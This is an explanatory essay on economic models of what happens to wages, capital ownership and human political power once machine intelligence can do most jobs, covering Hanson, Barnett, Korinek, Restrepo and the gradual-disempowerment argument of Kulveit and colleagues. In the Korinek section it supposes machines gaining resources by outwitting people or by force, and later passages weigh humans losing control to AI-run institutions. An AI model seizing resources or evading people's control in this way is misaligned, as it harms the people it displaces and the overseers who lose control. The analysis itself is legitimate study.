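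### Falling wages and rising incomes

In *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, Hanson models an economy in which doing one job better makes the other jobs more valuable. While computers are expensive, they do only a few jobs and raise the value of human labour in the rest. Once they are cheap enough to do most jobs, employers can build another machine instead of hiring a person, so wages fall with the price of computers while incomes rise.

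In his example, Hanson assumes that computer prices halve every two years, general technology improves by 1% a year, and the human population grows by 1.5% a year. Machine intelligence raises economic growth from 4.3% to 45% a year, so output doubles every 18 months. After ten years at those rates, output is 90 times as large and wages have fallen to 1/32 of their starting level. Someone who had kept a fixed fraction of all capital, including the machines, would be 90 times as rich.

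In Hanson's model, human income can rise rapidly if people hold a constant share of capital, either by owning the machines or by lending to them. The model doesn't explain why people would keep that share.

Human wages could also recover if customers wanted a real person to serve them. If such work kept a 5% share of output, wages would rise with the economy, but the economy would double every 27 months instead of every 18. *What remains scarce after AGI* (2026), an interview with the economists Alex Imas and Phil Trammell, starts from the idea that value goes to whatever stays scarce, and an early candidate is the "relational sector", where the human relationship is part of the service. Like Moravec's art niche, this work could support only as many people as its customers could pay.

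### When land runs short

Barnett expects land or energy to bring wages down eventually, even if people keep building more machines and tools. He represents output as

*Y* = *A* × *L*^*a* × *K*^*b* × *W*^*c*, with *a* + *b* + *c* = 1

where *A* is the level of technology, *L* is labour, *K* is capital such as factories, and *W* is land. Investment can increase labour and capital, but not land.

For illustration, let *a* be 0.6, *b* 0.3 and *c* 0.1. If digital workers make the labour force 1,000 times as large, and capital grows to match, output rises by a factor of 1,000^0.9, or about 500. Labour's share is split among 1,000 times as many workers, so the wage halves. The rent on each acre of land rises 500-fold. Labour as a whole still receives 60% of output, but the original human workers are a thousandth of the workforce and receive 0.06%. The rest of labour's share goes to the digital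 workers' owners.

Better technology could offset this. In the example, doubling *A* would restore the old wage. Barnett thinks innovation may well keep wages up for many years but doubts it can do so forever. Productivity growth of even 1% a year would multiply output per worker by about 10¹²⁹ over 30,000 years, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

Barnett's argument needs no assumption about who owns the land. Korinek (2018), in *Artificially Intelligent Agents in Our Economy*, makes that the central question. Economists normally treat people as agents and machines as objects that people own. Korinek treats them alike. Both supply labour, and both absorb output to maintain themselves or multiply, so that

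*X*ₕ + *X*ₘ = *Y*

where *X*ₕ is the output that goes to people and *X*ₘ is the output that goes to machines. Production also needs something nobody can make more of, such as land or energy.

Unproductive machines use resources that could have supported people. More productive machines can make enough extra output to support more people. How people and machines divide the output depends on who controls the resources. Machines might start with some, or accumulate them within the property system because they are more productive or more patient than people. They might also take resources outside that system, by outwitting people or by force. Computer viruses already take resources that nobody gave them. Korinek concludes that an economy in which machines produce only for machines is possible, even if the machines aren't conscious.

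UVA Darden's *The Rise of Artificially Intelligent Agents*, a summary of Korinek's work for business readers, describes people and machines as living in symbiosis and evolving together. Korinek thinks it would take deliberate effort to keep the relationship good for people. *The economics of transformative AI*, a summary of a later talk, gives his historical reason. For most of history, land was scarce and people were disposable. Human labour became scarce only with the Industrial Revolution, and AI might reverse that.

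### When computing is the scarce resource

The main model in *We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) doesn't include land, and its results for wages are much less gloomy. Restrepo assumes that AGI can do any job with enough computing, that the supply of computing keeps growing, and that computing is never free. Some jobs, such as producing energy or food, are bottlenecks, meaning the economy can't keep growing unless more of this work gets done. Other jobs, such as those in the arts or hospitality, may not be bottlenecks.

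Restrepo explains why machines would take over part of every bottleneck job, even those that people are relatively good at. Comparative advantage might suggest that people would keep a few of these jobs to themselves, but a fixed number of people can do only a fixed amount of work, so any bottleneck left entirely to them would eventually hold back everything else.

If every job is a bottleneck, output ends up as

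*Y* = *A* × (*Q* + *H*)

where *Q* is the economy's computing power, *H* is the computing power it would take to replace all human workers, and *A* is the output from each unit of computing. A worker's wage is then *A* times the computing needed to replace her, and labour's share of output is *H*/(*Q* + *H*).

Restrepo puts the world's computing capacity at about 10²¹ operations a second and cites estimates that it could one day reach 10⁵⁴. If replacing each of 8 billion workers took 10¹⁶ operations a second, *H* would be 8 × 10²⁵. Labour's share would be half when total computing reached *H*, and 0.008% when it reached 10³⁰. The wage would be the same at both points, but the owners of computing would be thousands of times richer at the second.

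Better software wouldn't necessarily reduce that wage. If it halved the computing needed for every job, each unit of computing would produce twice as much, so a worker who saved half as many units would still earn the same. But if it did so for only one trade, people in that trade would probably lose about half their pay.

Restrepo also argues that total wages can't fall below their level before AGI. A group of workers could always set up a zone without AI and produce what they did before. If they earn less than that in the economy with AI, that economy isn't using them efficiently, which contradicts his assumption of competitive markets.

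But the zone would need land and energy, and if machines have bid up their price, workers who own neither can't afford to return to their old way of life. Restrepo acknowledges that the argument fails if other resources are scarce. He replies that AI would help to expand their supply, and that even if it didn't, the combined income from wages and land would still rise. A farmer who owns her fields would benefit from that, but a farmer who rents them might not.

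Wages can also be high while labour's share of income is tiny in models where people and machines work well together. *The ambiguous effect of full automation on wages* describes an economy that could run without people, but in which each worker becomes more productive as capital grows. For example, suppose output is *K* + √(*KL*), where *K* is capital and labour, *L*, is fixed at one unit. When capital grows from 100 to 10,000, the wage rises from 5 to 50, while labour's share falls from 4.5% to 0.5%.

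Restrepo's results describe where the economy ends up, which could be a long way off. Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2026), in *Discussion*, praise his economic definition of AGI and say his striking predictions are about a world with both AGI and abundant computing. Computing is not abundant yet. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* includes an October 2026 estimate that the memory shipped through 2027 could run 33 to 171 million agents based on frontier models at once, or billions based on efficient open models. If each frontier agent did a person's work hour for hour, day and night, 171 million of them would do as much work as about 720 million people working 40 hours a week.

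However, prices are falling much faster than Hanson assumed. Epoch AI also finds that the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023, whereas computer prices that halve every two years fall 1.4-fold a year. The 13-fold figure comes from five benchmarks in maths, science and games of skill, so it doesn't show that the price of finished work has fallen as quickly.

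| Model | Who owns the capital | What limits output | Human labour's share | Human consumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hanson | People, if they keep a fixed fraction | Diminishing returns to all inputs | Falls towards zero, unless some jobs stay human | Can rise rapidly with income from capital |
| Korinek | People or machines | Land or energy | Declines | Depends on who commands resources, and could be zero |
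| Barnett | Left open | Land and energy in the long run | 0.06% in the example above | Can stay high if people have other income |
| Restrepo | Owners of computing, whoever they are | Computing and human skill | Falls towards zero | Total wages hold up; the rest depends on who owns computing |

Predictions about whether wages will fall differ mainly because the models rest on different assumptions about what stays scarce. None of the models shows that people would own the machines.

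### Owners who spend and owners who save

People who do own machines might still lose ground, because they have to live on something. If assets return 10% a year and an owner consumes a fifth of the return, her wealth grows two percentage points a year more slowly than that of a rival who consumes nothing. Suppose they start with equal wealth. By the formula for two groups that grow at different rates, her share after a century is

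1 / (1 + *e*^(0.02 × 100)) ≈ 12%

The rival could be a company that never pays a dividend, or one of Korinek's patient machines.

Her share has fallen from a half to an eighth, but at a continuous growth rate of 8% she is nearly 3,000 times as rich and can consume proportionally more of anything whose price hasn't risen. If she had kept her consumption at its original level, she would have about 44% of the total.

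Land is different because its supply is fixed. If its price rises in line with total wealth, an owner whose share has fallen from 50% to 12% can afford only about a quarter as much land as before, however many other things she can buy. She avoids this problem if she already owns the land she needs and doesn't sell it.

Even so, spending a fifth of her return is unlikely to ruin her. An economy growing 10% a year would take about 300 years to go from present energy use to the Sun's whole output. By then she would have about 0.2% of the total. If that meant 0.2% of the Sun's energy, it would be nearly five million times the sunlight that falls on the Earth. She is therefore in much less danger from other owners saving more than from losing her legal title.

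### Institutions that no longer need people

An owner's title depends on courts, police and governments. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that these institutions would keep serving people who contribute nothing to them. People influence institutions deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, but they also have influence because institutions need them. A government funded by its citizens' taxes has a reason to educate them, and one that relies on them to fight can't treat them too badly.

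AI could remove a government's need for its citizens. If most tax revenue comes from AI companies, the government gains little from a productive population. If machines do the policing and fighting, there are no human soldiers or police to refuse an order to fire on a crowd. If AI systems write and interpret the law, citizens may be unable to understand the rules they live under. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to rentier states, which live on income such as oil revenue and can more easily ignore their citizens.

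Companies that insist on close human oversight lose business to those that don't, and countries face similar pressure from their rivals. Companies that profit from automation can then use the money to lobby for laws that favour further automation. All of this can happen without anyone planning it, even if AI systems do exactly what their operators ask at every step.

Redistribution would replace lost wages, but it would also make citizens more dependent on their governments. Governments have so far needed their citizens' money, which has given them a reason to listen to their citizens. That reason would be weaker if most people lived on state payments.

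Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people may live better than they do now but direct a shrinking part of the economy. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to get necessities because machines have outbid them for land, energy and materials, or because the supply chains that served them have shut down.

David Duvenaud, one of the paper's authors, put the idea more bluntly in an interview with Rob Wiblin recorded in August 2025. He said that Western states have treated people well for the past two or three centuries because those states needed them. He also expects unemployment to make freedom harder for governments to tolerate. A government can put up with protest while most people have jobs to go to, but it might not if 30% or 40% of the population could block roads all day. If everyone lived on payments from a fixed fund, each group would gain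 by arguing that the others deserved less, although Duvenaud concedes that people might instead get the whole fund increased.

This is a good argument that people without property would lose influence, but it applies less directly to owners. A government that taxes AI profits still depends on whoever runs the AI companies. If shareholders run them, then by the same reasoning the government has a motive to keep shareholders happy. But if shareholders only collect dividends, the government could take their shares and the machines would keep working, so it would need them no more than it needs workers who have lost their jobs.

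### Whether ownership would last

In the interview, Wiblin raised the argument that if people own all the AI systems, the profits flow back to people, who should end up richer and in a sense more powerful than ever. Duvenaud replied that English aristocrats owned the land and had the political connections before the Industrial Revolution, yet mostly missed out on the new wealth. He added that kings once owned everything in their realms and ended up as figureheads.

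The aristocrats are a poor comparison for people who own AI systems, because other people owned the factories. They are more like a family whose wealth is in a house and a small business. The kings, who kept their titles while others took over the decisions, better fit the worry that owners could lose control. But the ministers and parliaments had ambitions of their own, which an AI system that faithfully served its owner would not have.

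Duvenaud puts the chance that much of what humanity values is destroyed by 2100 at 70–80%, but he doesn't claim to have shown that owners would lose everything. He says he has no "slam-dunk story" for why people wouldn't keep collecting some small rent forever, and he calls this one of the fuzzier parts of the argument. He thinks only that people would be in a very vulnerable position.

If machines were reliably loyal to their owners, an owner who contributed nothing to the economy might be much less vulnerable to losing her property. Carlsmith's imagined assistant defends its owner as well as earning money for her. It could read contracts too complicated for her, watch how companies spent her money, and warn her about legislation that threatened her savings. Anyone who wanted to seize her property would need machines of his own, and other owners would have reason to help stop him because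 they could be next.

That protection is weakest against governments. Duvenaud expects them to keep the most capable systems for themselves and deny citizens any system strong enough to organise a coup or an effective protest. A government can also take property lawfully by passing a tax, and the state's machines would collect it because they obey the government. So even perfectly obedient machines protect owners only if the people who command the state's machines want to protect those owners or have to.

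Wide ownership would make that more likely. Voters have a much stronger reason to defend a fund in which they all have a share than to defend the fortunes of a few thousand people. Restrepo suggests treating computing as a public resource, like land, and distributing its returns broadly. A shared fund would depend on a government that answered to its voters, so it would be much easier to secure while governments still needed them.

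How long that would be depends on the pace of change. *Why do we need social singularity?*, an August 2026 critique of Kulveit and colleagues' scenario, points out that such accounts assume AI progress continues without interruption while people gradually lose power. That assumption is open to doubt, because a gradual loss gives people time to react. Workers who see their jobs disappearing would still have votes, and for some years they could strike. They might use that power to slow AI down or to demand a permanent stake in it. Kulveit and colleagues would answer that a country that slowed down would fall behind its rivals, so the objection is strongest if several powerful countries act together.

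A stake that survived the transition could still come under pressure much later. Duvenaud expects a long, comfortable period in which people enjoy cheap goods and face little competition from machines for what they own. The danger returns when growth makes land or power scarce again. A small group living on an acre of land might then seem "criminally decadent", because the same resources could run millions of digital minds that others considered more deserving. If humans needed far more resources than digital minds did, people who wanted to take the land could claim to be doing good.

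Korinek's proposals for this stage include a guaranteed subsistence income and a human reservation, in which people hold restricted property rights to scarce resources. If the restrictions included a ban on selling, machines couldn't outbid people for the land that feeds them, and people couldn't exchange it for a fortune and then spend the money. People and their governments would also have to turn down offers that grew more tempting every year.
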